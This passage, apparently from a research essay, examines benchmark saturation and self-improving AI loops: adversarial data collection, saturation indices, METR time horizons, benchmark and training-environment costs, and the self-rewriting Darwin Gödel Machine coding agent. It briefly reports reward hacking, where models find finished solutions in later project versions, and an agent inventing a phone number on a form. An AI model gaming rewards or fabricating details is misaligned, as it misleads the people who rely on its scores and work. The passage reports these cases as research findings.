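| 2nd | 1, and 21 to 39 | 2.5% | 3.75% |
| 3rd | 1, and 40 to 58 | 2.5% | 4.2% |
| 21st | 1 to 20 again | 2.5% | 9.4% |

For example, half of the second model's training mix is original questions, of which it gets 2.5% wrong, and the other half is questions the first model got wrong, of which it gets 5% wrong. Its average error is 3.75%, well within the 10% limit.

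The writers report question 1 every time. But it is only one of 20 questions in each error set, so its share of the mix never reaches 5%. Builders are allowed to get 10% wrong, so they never have to fix it. By the 21st model, the mix contains the original questions and 20 error sets, and each of these 21 parts has a weight of 1/21. The model can therefore repeat all of the first model's mistakes and still pass. This is the forgetting that Kiela and colleagues worried about. Every model gets question 1 wrong, so the vote does too, and its error is at least 1/800, or ε²/8, however many rounds follow.

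The proof shows only that progress can stall. Because 11ε² is 88 times as large as ε²/8, later rounds could still help considerably without contradicting it. To see what usually happens, Shirali and colleagues simulated the loop with small models, 100 times on a set of photographs and 50 times on SNLI. Although a perfect score was possible by design, the average error levelled off above zero. Runs whose errors overlapped in the way the construction describes tended to end up worse.

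Wrong or debatable answers make the problem worse. Suppose 5% of questions have random answers and ε is 1%. The first model gets about half of the random ones wrong, which is 2.5% of all questions, and at most another 1% through its own mistakes. At least 71% of the errors the writers find are therefore on questions with random answers. The questions that produced those errors make up half of the next mix, so the share of questions with random answers rises from 5% to at least 38%.

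Shirali and colleagues also propose a hierarchical design. It runs three rounds as before and combines the three models into one by voting. The question writers then look for errors in the combined model, and those errors go into the starting mix for another three rounds. After a third such block, the three combined models vote. If D₀ matches D, the final error is at most 543ε³, and in the worst case it is at least ε³/2.

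For small enough ε, the hierarchical design is better than any number of ordinary rounds, but the constants are large. With ε at 1%, its upper bound is 0.054%, compared with 0.11% for the ordinary design, and above about 2% the hierarchical bound is weaker. The hierarchical design is guaranteed to beat the ordinary one's worst case only when 543ε³ is smaller than ε²/8, which requires ε to be below about 0.023%. It also takes nine rounds of model building in a fixed order, and Shirali and colleagues thought that adding more layers might be impractical.

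A modern self-improvement loop breaks several of these assumptions, most importantly that ε stays the same. Developers now replace a model with one that has more computing power, better training data or better tools, so the error that the theory treats as fixed falls between rounds. In an appendix, Shirali and colleagues let the model grow more complex with every round, and the error can then fall to zero, though the methods are too slow or too demanding to use. A coding agent may also use a benchmark only to choose between versions and never train on its tasks, and it usually keeps a single version rather than taking a vote. The population of questions also changes when developers move to a new kind of task. The stall at three rounds is therefore a poor forecast for today's systems. The warning about bad answer keys still applies, because any process that collects a model's apparent errors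 will also collect mistakes in the key.

### Twenty rounds of writing

Before that theory appeared, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran the procedure for 20 rounds in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. To make this feasible, they used only ten passages from old books and two possible answers. Each round took about a day. They collected 11,000 hypotheses in each of three ways: with no model for the writers to fool, with a fixed model, and with a model retrained after every round.

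| | No model | Fixed model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses that passed checking | 7,684 | 7,102 | 6,911 |
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| How often writers fooled the model | – | roughly constant | fell over the rounds |
| Accuracy of a newer model, ALBERT, after training | 83.1% | 84.6% | 85.8% |

Writers kept fooling the fixed model at about the same rate but succeeded less often against the updated one. Those facing the updated model wrote grammatically more complex sentences as it improved, while complexity stayed about the same in the other two groups. Updating the model therefore led people to write harder questions.

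To compare the models fairly, Wallace and colleagues worked with five other researchers to write 1,000 test questions about the same passages without trying to defeat a model. They dropped 21 unclear questions. Training on ordinary questions gave the best results for the first four rounds. By round 20, the model trained on questions from the updated group made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary questions, and it also beat the model from the fixed group. Questions written against a model cost about twice as much each, but Wallace and colleagues still considered them better value.

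The gain continued well past three rounds. This does not contradict the theory, because the theory describes a worst case and a vote among models. The researchers stopped at 20 rounds because accuracy on their validation questions had begun to level off. After about 700 training questions on each passage, the best RoBERTa model reached 84.4%, while people averaged 93.2%.

The twenty rounds of training apparently improved the model only on these ten passages. On two outside tests of the same task, the models from all three groups did about as well as the model they had started from. Wallace and colleagues chose so small a set in order to imitate what a much larger effort might achieve. More varied passages might have led to broader gains, but the experiment can't show that.

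### When the model is better than the writers

A question counts only if the model gets it wrong and people agree on the right answer. Both conditions become harder to meet as the model improves. About one question in five or six met them in round 1 of Adversarial NLI, and one in twelve did in round 2. If a model missed only one question in a thousand, writers would have to write about a thousand for each one that counted.

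More of the model's apparent errors also turn out to be the writer's. In round 1, checkers confirmed 62% of the cases where the model disagreed with the writer, but in rounds 2 and 3 they confirmed only 49%. This share would keep falling as models improved. Suppose 5% of writers' answers are wrong or debatable, and the model disagrees with all of those. If the model makes real mistakes on another 20% of questions, four-fifths of the disagreements are real mistakes by the model. If it makes real mistakes on only 1%, a sixth are. The checkers then have to pick out that sixth, and they make mistakes too. In the 20-round experiment, individual workers disagreed with the experts' answers about 7% of the time, even after the researchers had removed the unclear questions.

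Writers only need to find something the model does badly, though, and be able to recognise the mistake. OpenAI Five, for example, still lost to some teams in its public trial. A language model that outscores most people could have similar blind spots, and writers could go on finding them for a long time. But people have to agree that the model was wrong in a language task, whereas the game's rules determined when OpenAI Five had lost.

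Better question writers raise the limit. Kiela and colleagues predicted that linguists skilled at probing models would become essential, because casual workers were already struggling. But experts cost more, and a model can eventually become too good for them to defeat as well. Alternatively, AI systems could write the questions, or the benchmark could use only tasks where a program can check the answer. Checking answers by program would remove the need for people to agree on them, but it would exclude much of what makes language difficult.

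The successor to Dynabench has not yet settled whether the method speeds up progress. Kiela and colleagues hypothesised in 2021 that collecting data with people and models in the loop would do so, and as of July 2025, MLCommons' *Data-centric ML* still listed this as its key scientific question. The group planned to add three tasks a year, including a major one on a subject such as safety, and to adapt the platform for experiments with large language models. It was also still looking for a sustainable way to fund the research. People can always write another round of questions, but Dynabench's approach requires paying them to do so every time the model improves.

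## How fast benchmarks saturate

How often people have to write new questions, for Dynabench or any other benchmark, depends on how long the old ones stay useful.

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tried to measure saturation across 60 language-model benchmarks. They took most of the benchmarks from reports that large AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. A group of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size, format and top five scores.

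### A formula for saturation

People often call a benchmark saturated once scores pass some level, such as 90%. Akhtar and colleagues asked instead whether the best models' scores are too close together to tell the models apart. Let s₁ be the highest score, s₅ the fifth highest and n the number of questions:

- SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n^0.5]
- R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE
- Saturation index = exp(−R²)

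SE is the standard error of the difference, roughly the amount by which chance would move the gap between the two scores. If the top five models tie, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows relative to SE, the index falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues class an index below 0.01 as very low, 0.01 to 0.3 as low, 0.3 to 0.7 as moderate, 0.7 to 0.9 as high, and 0.9 or more as very high.

Suppose the best model scores 90% on a 400-question benchmark and the fifth-best scores 86%. The square root of 400 is 20, so SE = √[(0.09 + 0.1204) / 20] = 0.103. R is then 0.04 / 0.103 = 0.39, and the index is 0.86, which is high.

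Akhtar and colleagues divide by the square root of n when they calculate the standard error, whereas the usual formula divides by n. They chose the square root because a few benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of questions, and the usual formula would give those a tiny standard error and a very low index. This choice greatly affects the index. If you divide by 400 in the example instead of 20, SE falls to 0.023, R rises to 1.74 and the index drops to 0.05, which is low.

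The study gives five worked cases. The last column below repeats each calculation with the raw number of questions.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth | Index | Index with raw test size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
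| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

Only 18% of the 60 benchmarks stayed in the same category when Akhtar and colleagues switched to the raw test size, and only 23% did when they ignored test size altogether. They point out that the ranking of the benchmarks barely changed (correlations of 0.92 and 0.88) and that most benchmarks moved only to a neighbouring category, though three of the five in the table moved further. The ranking is therefore much more trustworthy than any count of saturated benchmarks.

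The square root probably overstates saturation on large tests. If the best model scores 90% on 10,000 questions and the fifth scores 87.5%, the gap is 250 questions, or more than five ordinary standard errors, yet the index is 0.73. Some inflation of the standard error is reasonable, though, because the ordinary formula leaves out other sources of error, such as differences in prompts and mistakes in the answer key.

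### What the study found

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than 24 months old and 54.5% among those older than 60 months, but the trend was not statistically significant. For a self-improvement loop, the 42.9% matters more than the trend, because it suggests that a new benchmark has a good chance of losing its resolution within two years.

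The sample may understate the effect of age. Akhtar and colleagues needed up-to-date leaderboards, so they left out benchmarks that developers had stopped using, some of which were probably the most saturated. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 were released without scores on MMLU or MATH-500, two older tests that top models had nearly mastered. It also warns that a developer may drop a test because of its cost or an unflattering result.

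Test size was the other consistent predictor, with larger benchmarks less saturated. This finding is partly circular because the index formula includes the number of questions, so a larger test gets a lower index for the same pair of scores. Larger tests do distinguish models better, but the regression is not independent evidence of that.

Benchmark authors often keep their questions private so that models can't train on them. Akhtar and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that this delays saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks they studied were private, which is too few to rule out anything but a very large effect. The evidence on expert curation is a little stronger. Benchmarks curated by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, and Akhtar and colleagues cite ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as one that had resisted saturation. ARC Prize, which runs ARC-AGI, has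 since verified scores of about 98% on the first version.

Akhtar and colleagues also recommend updating benchmarks regularly, and cite Dynabench as a design that resists saturation, though it wasn't in their sample. Their sample did include LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, which both add new questions over time and had indices of 0.99 and 0.77. LiveBench's updates are meant to stop models from memorising answers. New questions of the same difficulty can prevent memorisation without separating the best models any better.

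A different definition of saturation gives a very different count. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared the best model with the median one and found the gap too small on only 4 of 56 benchmarks. That test suits someone choosing between a strong model and an average one. But a self-improvement loop has to compare a system with a slightly altered copy of itself, so the small gaps between top models are more relevant to it.

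### Mastery and lost resolution

Top scores can bunch together because the models have mastered the task or because the test is too coarse to show how they differ. Akhtar and colleagues call bunching near a benchmark's ceiling "saturation" and bunching elsewhere "stagnation". Their index can't distinguish the two, because it measures only the bunching and they take the highest score so far as the ceiling. LiveBench has the highest index of the five cases, although its best models scored only about 79%.

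A benchmark that can no longer resolve small differences is often easier to fix than one the agent has mastered. If two versions of an agent both score around 90% and one is truly better by a single point, the test needs about 7,200 questions for that point to equal two standard errors of the difference, with the scores treated as independent. A paired comparison could need fewer, since both versions answer the same questions. Either way, the self-improvement loop needs more measurements of the same kind, not a harder benchmark. More questions of that kind won't help if the agent has mastered everything the benchmark covers.

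The two problems tend to occur together. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points out that models master the easy questions first, so a shrinking share of the test remains informative.

A stricter scoring rule can restore some of a benchmark's ability to distinguish between strong models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) aims to find easy tasks that strong models still get wrong, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. It tests 18 models on 544 prompts, grouped into families of four related prompts. The top five models scored between 96% and 98% on single attempts, but they averaged 85.8%, with a range of 80.5% to 92.4%, when they had to succeed consistently across a family. A self-improvement loop that selected on the consistency score would still have room to improve.

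Transcripts of how a model solved a task may also help. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used transcripts of only the correct solutions, from older benchmarks and models, to predict how the models would do on harder questions. The transcripts contained information that the scores did not, but the predictions underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025. The method may therefore be least reliable when a self-improvement loop produces a new kind of system, which is when the loop's owner would most want accurate predictions.

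### Are benchmarks wearing out faster?

Yao's complaint that benchmarks get solved "increasingly soon" is hard to check against a survey that looked at each benchmark once. An older study followed scores over time. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, collected results on 3,765 benchmarks in language and computer vision, mostly from before today's chatbots. They had enough data to sort 1,079 histories of record scores, from 654 benchmarks, into three shapes:

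| Shape of the record scores | Histories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then a plateau | 378 | 35% |
| Long plateau, then a sudden rise | 241 | 22% |

Ott and colleagues thought early plateaus had become more common in recent years. But a plateau could mean that researchers had lost interest, and many benchmarks never attracted much interest. Only about half had results from three or more dates. They also estimated that the database held only around a third of published record scores, so some of the plateaus may be due to missing data.

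In the third shape, which describes more than a fifth of these histories, scores hardly moved for a long time and then jumped. People kept working through the flat period, or came back with a method they had developed elsewhere. A self-improvement loop would have had little feedback to guide it until the jump.

The two studies can't be combined to measure a speed-up, because one followed records and the other compared the top five models at one time. Histories of individual hard tests are more direct evidence. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, appeared in November 2023 with a best score of 38.8%. About two years later, Akhtar and colleagues recorded 87.7%.

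Humanity's Last Exam came out in early 2025 as a much harder replacement for such tests, with questions in subjects from chemistry to law. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the top score rose from 13.4% at the exam's release to 44.7% by April 2026. Akhtar and colleagues had given the exam a low saturation index, but as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) stresses, an index describes one group of models at one date. By late October 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis had moved the exam to a list of "legacy evaluations" in its guide, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, and replaced it in the company's main index with a 1,000-question set called HLE-Diamond. The exam had been in that index for less than two years, although its removal doesn't prove that any model had mastered it.

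Other benchmarks didn't last long either. OpenAI abandoned the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, Epoch AI declared the hardest tier of its FrontierMath problems saturated about 14 months after launch, and the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to over 60% within six months. The blogger thezvi's post *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* lists nine tests from the charts OpenAI published when it released GPT-6.2 in November 2026. None of the nine is among the 60 that Akhtar and colleagues had studied, though one, Artificial Analysis' index, contains successors to some of them.

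These tests are famous, and people notice a famous test most when models saturate it, so they are a poor sample of benchmarks in general. But they fairly represent the benchmarks that developers were trying hardest to beat, and a self-improvement loop would likewise optimize hard for its benchmarks.

### METR's time horizons

The nonprofit METR built a test meant to avoid a fixed ceiling by measuring difficulty in human working time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a range of tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. Each model is scored by its 50% time horizon, which, unlike a percentage, has no maximum. The horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds on half of its attempts. If a model solves most one-hour tasks, about half of the four-hour ones and few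 ten-hour ones, its horizon is around four hours.

METR's set of tasks has a ceiling. To estimate a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. In January, METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For its successor, Opus 4.6, Understanding AI reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours.

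Adding tasks to a benchmark extends its range but also changes its measurements of existing models. When METR (2026) revised its task set, the estimated time horizon of GPT-5 rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as those taking 30, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The rate of progress seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the treatment of the human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, while a plausible systematic error could change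 the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

The revised task set could reliably measure the most capable models for less than four months. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a time horizon of "at least 16 hours". It warned that it could not measure reliably beyond that point with its current tasks, very few of which were that long. On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced successor evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update included much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models were still weaker on work that needs judgement than on coding.

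Models had become too capable for the old tasks to measure, but they had not mastered the work those tasks represented. METR says that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and that agents do much worse when someone assesses the whole result instead of running an automatic check. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that time horizons like these greatly overstate what AI can do in real research.

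For about six months, METR had no reliable way to tell a model with a 20-hour horizon from one with a 60-hour horizon. METR uses its tasks to measure models, not to train them, so no self-improvement loop stalled. But a developer using the same tasks to choose between versions would have been selecting largely on noise at the top of the range while people wrote longer tasks.

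## What a harder target costs to build

METR went about six months without tasks long enough for the best models. Avoiding such gaps depends on how quickly people can build a harder test and how much they will pay for it. On a 2026 podcast from Epoch AI, a research organisation that builds benchmarks, the host Anson Ho said a new benchmark could cost millions of dollars and still saturate within a year or two. He asked his colleagues Greg Burnham and Tom Adamczewski whether benchmarks were doomed.

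Adamczewski agreed that benchmarks cost more to build as AI can do more impressive tasks, but he suspected that their value would rise too. He argued that if every other benchmark were saturated, the one team with a working benchmark would have something very valuable. Burnham suggested comparing the cost of benchmarks with AI companies' revenue, which is also growing.

Time is harder to get than money. Ho worried that a benchmark could take six months to build and be saturated by the end. Burnham suggested releasing small benchmarks quickly. A builder can spend half a day trying to get a current model to do a useful task and, if it fails, build a benchmark around that task. Adamczewski, who was the main engineer on his latest benchmark, MirrorCode, thought three engineers would have finished it much faster. When pressed, he guessed that AI tools doubled his speed, but he warned that people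 are bad at estimating this.

Burnham also argued that a benchmark saturated on release is still useful because it shows people what AI can do. That is true for measurement, but a self-improvement loop would get nothing from such a benchmark, so Epoch's optimism only partly applies to these loops.

### GPQA and MirrorCode

GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from 2023, is Burnham's example of worthwhile effort. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes how the difficulty of the questions was tested. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 multiple-choice questions, and other experts in the same field got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got only 34% right, although they spent more than half an hour per question on average and could search the web. The Diamond subset contains the 198 questions that both expert checkers got right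 and most of the non-experts got wrong. If three non-experts tried each of the 448 questions, they spent more than 670 hours in total.

Burnham thinks GPQA was not really saturated until the winter of 2025, two years after its release. It outlasted some mathematics benchmarks that the first reasoning models mastered immediately. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* now lists it as an archived benchmark, with the top three models between 94.7% and 95.5% in September 2026.

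MirrorCode also took a lot of effort to build, but models could already solve much of it before it was finished. In each task, an agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. It gets the documentation, some example tests and a copy of the program that it can run. Epoch AI counts a task as solved only if the new program gives exactly the same output as the original on every test, including the roughly one third of tests that the agent never sees. The correct answers come from running the original program, so nobody has to write an answer key.

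Adamczewski liked this format because he could make it harder by choosing bigger programs, from utilities of ten lines up to the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions. But models had already saturated many of the early tasks by the time he recorded the podcast. They could rebuild a converter for formatted text of about 16,000 lines of code, a job he guessed would take an engineer several weeks without AI. They could not yet rebuild Pkl, a programming language from Apple.

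Rein's *MirrorCode* (2026) announced preliminary results in April, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced the full benchmark in June. By then Claude Opus 4.7 had rebuilt the 61,000-line program Pkl (Clark, *Import AI 466*, 2026). Models had rebuilt 17 of the 25 programs perfectly at least once and passed over 99% of the tests on four more. MirrorCode was still some way from saturation, because a single perfect run doesn't mean a model succeeds reliably. The best model averaged 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode task*. Epoch estimated that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%.

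A benchmark like this is also expensive to use. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines, almost perfectly in 14 hours for $251. Epoch believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. MirrorCode's programs are open source, so models may remember some of the original code. A single run of one of the largest tasks took 19 days and cost $2,600. Epoch's leaderboard now excludes the small programs and uses 30 tasks, each run three times. If the average run cost as much as gotree, scoring one model would cost about $22,600. Testing 100 altered agents this way in a self-improvement loop would cost over $2 million, as much as an expensive benchmark costs to build.

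### Giving up the old recipe

In Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), Burnham describes the recipe for GPQA and similar tests. The tasks used only text, took people a few hours at most, were easy to grade, and could be done by human experts better than by AI. He thinks this recipe is obsolete and that new benchmarks have to give up at least one of these four properties, which takes more time and money.

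| Property given up | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Matching furniture parts to the steps in an IKEA manual | Low: one person can still make a benchmark in a week |
| Short tasks | Rebuilding a large program, or playing a long series of card games | Running each attempt for hours or days |
| Easy grading | Judges marking AI answers at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | Experts' time, and slower results |
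| Within expert human ability | Unsolved mathematics problems whose solutions a program can check | Finding suitable problems |

Visual tasks are the cheapest way to build a harder benchmark, and the top models scored only about 40% on the IKEA test. But Burnham says AI is improving rapidly at visual reasoning too, so these tasks may not stay hard for long.

Benchmarks that go beyond human ability look best for a self-improvement loop, because a program can still grade the answers. Burnham includes optimisation problems, such as making numerical software run faster, where the test continues after a system matches the best human result. The hard part is thinking of the problems. Many mathematicians can contribute at once to FrontierMath: Open Problems, Epoch's set of unsolved problems, but each problem must also be interesting and checkable by a program. Burnham reviews them all himself, and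 he hasn't been impressed by the ones AI systems suggest.

Giving up easy grading is the most awkward choice for a loop, because every altered version needs a score. The olympiad's way of grading had developed over decades. Two judges marked each solution using detailed instructions for that year's problems, and they adjusted those instructions as new issues came up. Burnham would like to borrow other systems in which people already judge each other's work, such as peer review and short-story prizes. He admits that some academic fields are short of reviewers, and that people would no longer be able to test each new model as soon as it came out.

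The CRUX project gives up both short tasks and easy grading. Its 17 researchers give an agent one long task in the real world and study the record of what it did. They call this an open-world evaluation. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, describe the first one, in which an agent had to create a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The costs were:

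- Setting up the agent took eight hours of human work and about $50 of computing.
- Building and submitting the app took the agent 45 minutes and about $25.
- Apple took 10 days to approve the app. The agent checked for news every five minutes, which accounted for most of the total cost of about $1,000.

The agent needed help once, when it couldn't find its login details. It also invented a phone number for Apple's form. Kapoor and colleagues think the same result could have cost far less. But cheaper computing would not have shortened the wait for Apple, and a self-improvement loop that relied on such tests would have to wait each time.

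Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that these tests can't compare agents, because two runs of the same agent may differ more than two different agents do. Running two versions 100 times each would cost $200,000 at the original price and add many breathing-exercise apps to the App Store's queue. The researchers accept these limits because they think that any task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough to optimise for. A self-improvement loop needs such a task, so it may improve mainly at work that people can specify precisely.

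### The market for training environments

AI developers also buy targets in bulk, in the form of reinforcement-learning environments. These are simulated workplaces or problems with an automatic reward, in which a model learns by trial and error. One might be a copy of Airbnb, where the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom flat for certain dates and a program checks the answer. Barber and Denain collected information from 18 people at companies that make or use these environments. Developers can also use the environments as benchmarks, but an employee of one supplier estimated that demand for training was 10 to 20 times greater.

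SemiAnalysis counted more than 35 new companies selling environments. Established data suppliers such as Surge and Mercor sell them too, and AI developers make some of their own. Much of the information on prices comes from people in the industry, who may have reasons to make the market look large.

| Purchase | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 |
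| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Supply contract | often six or seven figures a quarter |

Two founders told Barber and Denain that exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as a shared licence.

Total spending is much less certain. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year, though it may have spent much less. Wing VC, an investment firm, estimated in *RL Environments for Agentic AI* that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year and expected that to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. At the usual prices, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. That sum is about 5% of the roughly $19 billion that Barber and Denain cite as OpenAI's projected research computing bill for 2026.

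Quality seems to be a tighter limit than money. The people Barber and Denain interviewed worried most about reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the task was meant to measure. In a coding task, for example, it may find the finished solution in a later version of the same project. One founder said preventing this took many rounds of checking. A researcher complained that the website copies suppliers hastily built with AI were too buggy to be useful. Another founder said that managing experts and checking their work is hard, though finding them isn't especially hard. Suppliers even have to make sure their contractors aren't using a language model to write the tasks.

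Each task is also useful only for a limited time. Common training methods compare several attempts at the same task, so a model learns nothing if they all fail or all succeed. Interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. (A model that succeeds 2% of the time has a 73% chance of at least one success in 64.) One researcher suggested dropping a task once the model succeeds in about 70% of attempts. Buyers therefore want tasks of many difficulties, so that practice on the easier ones helps the model start solving the harder ones.

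This market is good at providing the next step, where Stanley and Lehman concede that objectives work well. It is less likely to provide steps whose value nobody can see yet. One founder said AI developers focus heavily on what is valuable and quantifiable, so he expected office tasks such as filing expense reports to grow quickly. Few developers will pay for a skill that is neither useful now nor easy to score, even if a later advance turns out to depend on it.

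### Can AI take over the building?

If AI systems could build good environments themselves, the supply might grow as the models improve. A reader on Redwood Research's blog argued that this was a plausible route to recursive self-improvement and asked why a post on AI progress had not given it more weight. The reader also questioned whether AI was many years away from building challenging environments on its own.

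Training would still be expensive if tasks were cheaper. In the same discussion, another reader objected that an estimate of $10 to $1,000 in computing to train on one hard software task was 10 to 100 times too low, because developers probably wanted around 10,000 attempts at each task. At the estimated $0.10 to $1 per attempt, that comes to between $1,000 and $10,000. Barber and Denain cite a figure of $2,400 per task for computing from Mechanize, a company that makes environments. If that is about right, even free tasks would save less than half the combined cost of a $2,000 task and the computing to train on it, and the greater benefit would be getting more tasks sooner.

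Parts of the work already look ready to automate. MirrorCode suggests that AI can copy some software for a few hundred dollars, although matching a command-line program is much easier than convincingly copying Slack. Choosing worthwhile tasks is harder to automate. Adamczewski said AI systems lacked good taste in programs for MirrorCode, but they could keep generating ideas for him to choose from, and newer models were getting better. Burnham guessed that it would be six months to three years before someone could ask an AI system for a benchmark in a given field, leaning towards the later end.

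### Six months against a moving frontier

As an illustration, suppose a team designs a benchmark on which today's best model would score 30%, and the benchmark stops being useful once the best score reaches 90%. Building it takes six months with human labour alone, or three months if AI doubles the speed of all the work. If the best score rises by r points every month, including during construction, and building takes B months, the benchmark is useful for (90 − 30)/r − B months after release.

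In the slow case, scores rise 26 percentage points a year, based on the estimated gain on MirrorCode from 30% to 56%. In the fast case, they rise 10 points a month, close to the rate on ARC-AGI-3 in the six months after its release.

| Rate of progress | Human labour alone (six months) | With the 2x speed-up (three months) |
|---|---|---|
| 26 points a year | 43% at release, useful for 22 months | 36.5% at release, useful for 25 months |
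| 10 points a month | 90% at release, already saturated | 60% at release, useful for 3 months |

In the slow case, the speed-up hardly matters. In the fast case, a single team with AI help could only just keep up, finishing each new benchmark as the previous one saturated. But Adamczewski's guess was about his own technical work, and AI may not speed up the rest, such as recruiting experts and checking their answers. If AI doubled the speed of only half the work, building would take four and a half months and the benchmark would last six weeks. Three teams with staggered schedules could still prevent a gap, at three times the cost.

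Extra teams can't help if every benchmark is saturated by the time it is finished. The teams would have to start with harder tasks. A starting score of 10% would add two months before saturation in the fast case, though a loop gets little guidance from a test that its agent nearly always fails. If AI doubled the pace of AI research as well, scores would rise by 20 points a month, and the team with the 2x speed-up would finish its benchmark on the day it saturated.

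## SWE-bench and coding agents that rewrite themselves

A succession of benchmarks helps a self-improvement loop only if the loop can improve its scores on them. The most direct evidence that a loop can do this comes from software. In 2025 a coding agent raised its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, from 20% to 50% by rewriting its own code. Within a year OpenAI, which had assembled the set, stopped reporting scores on it because many of the harder tasks were faulty and models had seen some of the answers.

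### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The agent came from a system called the Darwin Gödel Machine. The original Gödel machine is a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such a proof is impossible in practice for most changes to a real AI system. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a benchmark score.

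Their system starts with a single agent, which consists of a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. The model never changes. What the agent can rewrite is its harness, the code around the model. Each iteration produces one new agent in four steps:

1. **Choice of parent.** The system picks an agent from an archive of earlier ones. A high score raises an agent's chance of selection and each child it already has lowers it, but no agent's chance falls to zero.
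2. **Self-edit.** A fixed routine turns the logs of the parent's benchmark attempts into a proposal for a new feature. The parent then adds that feature to its own code.
3. **Score.** The new agent tries 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it tries 50 more. If it solves over 40% of the 60 and ranks among the top two so far, it tries another 140.
4. **Archive.** Any new agent that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

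As a simplified example of parent selection, suppose an agent's chance of being chosen were proportional to its score divided by one plus its number of children. An agent at 50% with nine children would have a weight of 5, and an agent at 30% with one child would have a weight of 15. The search would then pick the weaker agent three times as often, because it has explored so few of that agent's possible descendants.

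After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks it tried, up from 20.0%. The run took about two weeks and reportedly cost around $22,000, roughly what it would cost to score a single model on the large MirrorCode programs. Some new features were simple, such as viewing a file by line numbers and replacing a piece of text instead of the whole file. Others changed how the agent worked. For example, it learned to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. The best agent scored about as well as the best open-source agent whose score the SWE-bench team had reproduced, but worse than the best closed-source agents.

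On a second benchmark, Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the agent's score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search. On the full benchmark, which included tasks that played no part in selecting the agent, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain nearly a third smaller. Some drop of this kind is normal when a search keeps the best of many noisy scores.

Zhang and colleagues also ran two weakened versions of the system. In one, the original agent made every edit, so the editor never improved. Its scores rose early, then levelled off. The other had no archive and always edited the latest working agent, so one bad edit made later progress harder. Both did worse than the full system on both benchmarks.

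The improved harness also helped in settings where the search had never tested it:

| Search | Test | Starting agent | Improved agent |
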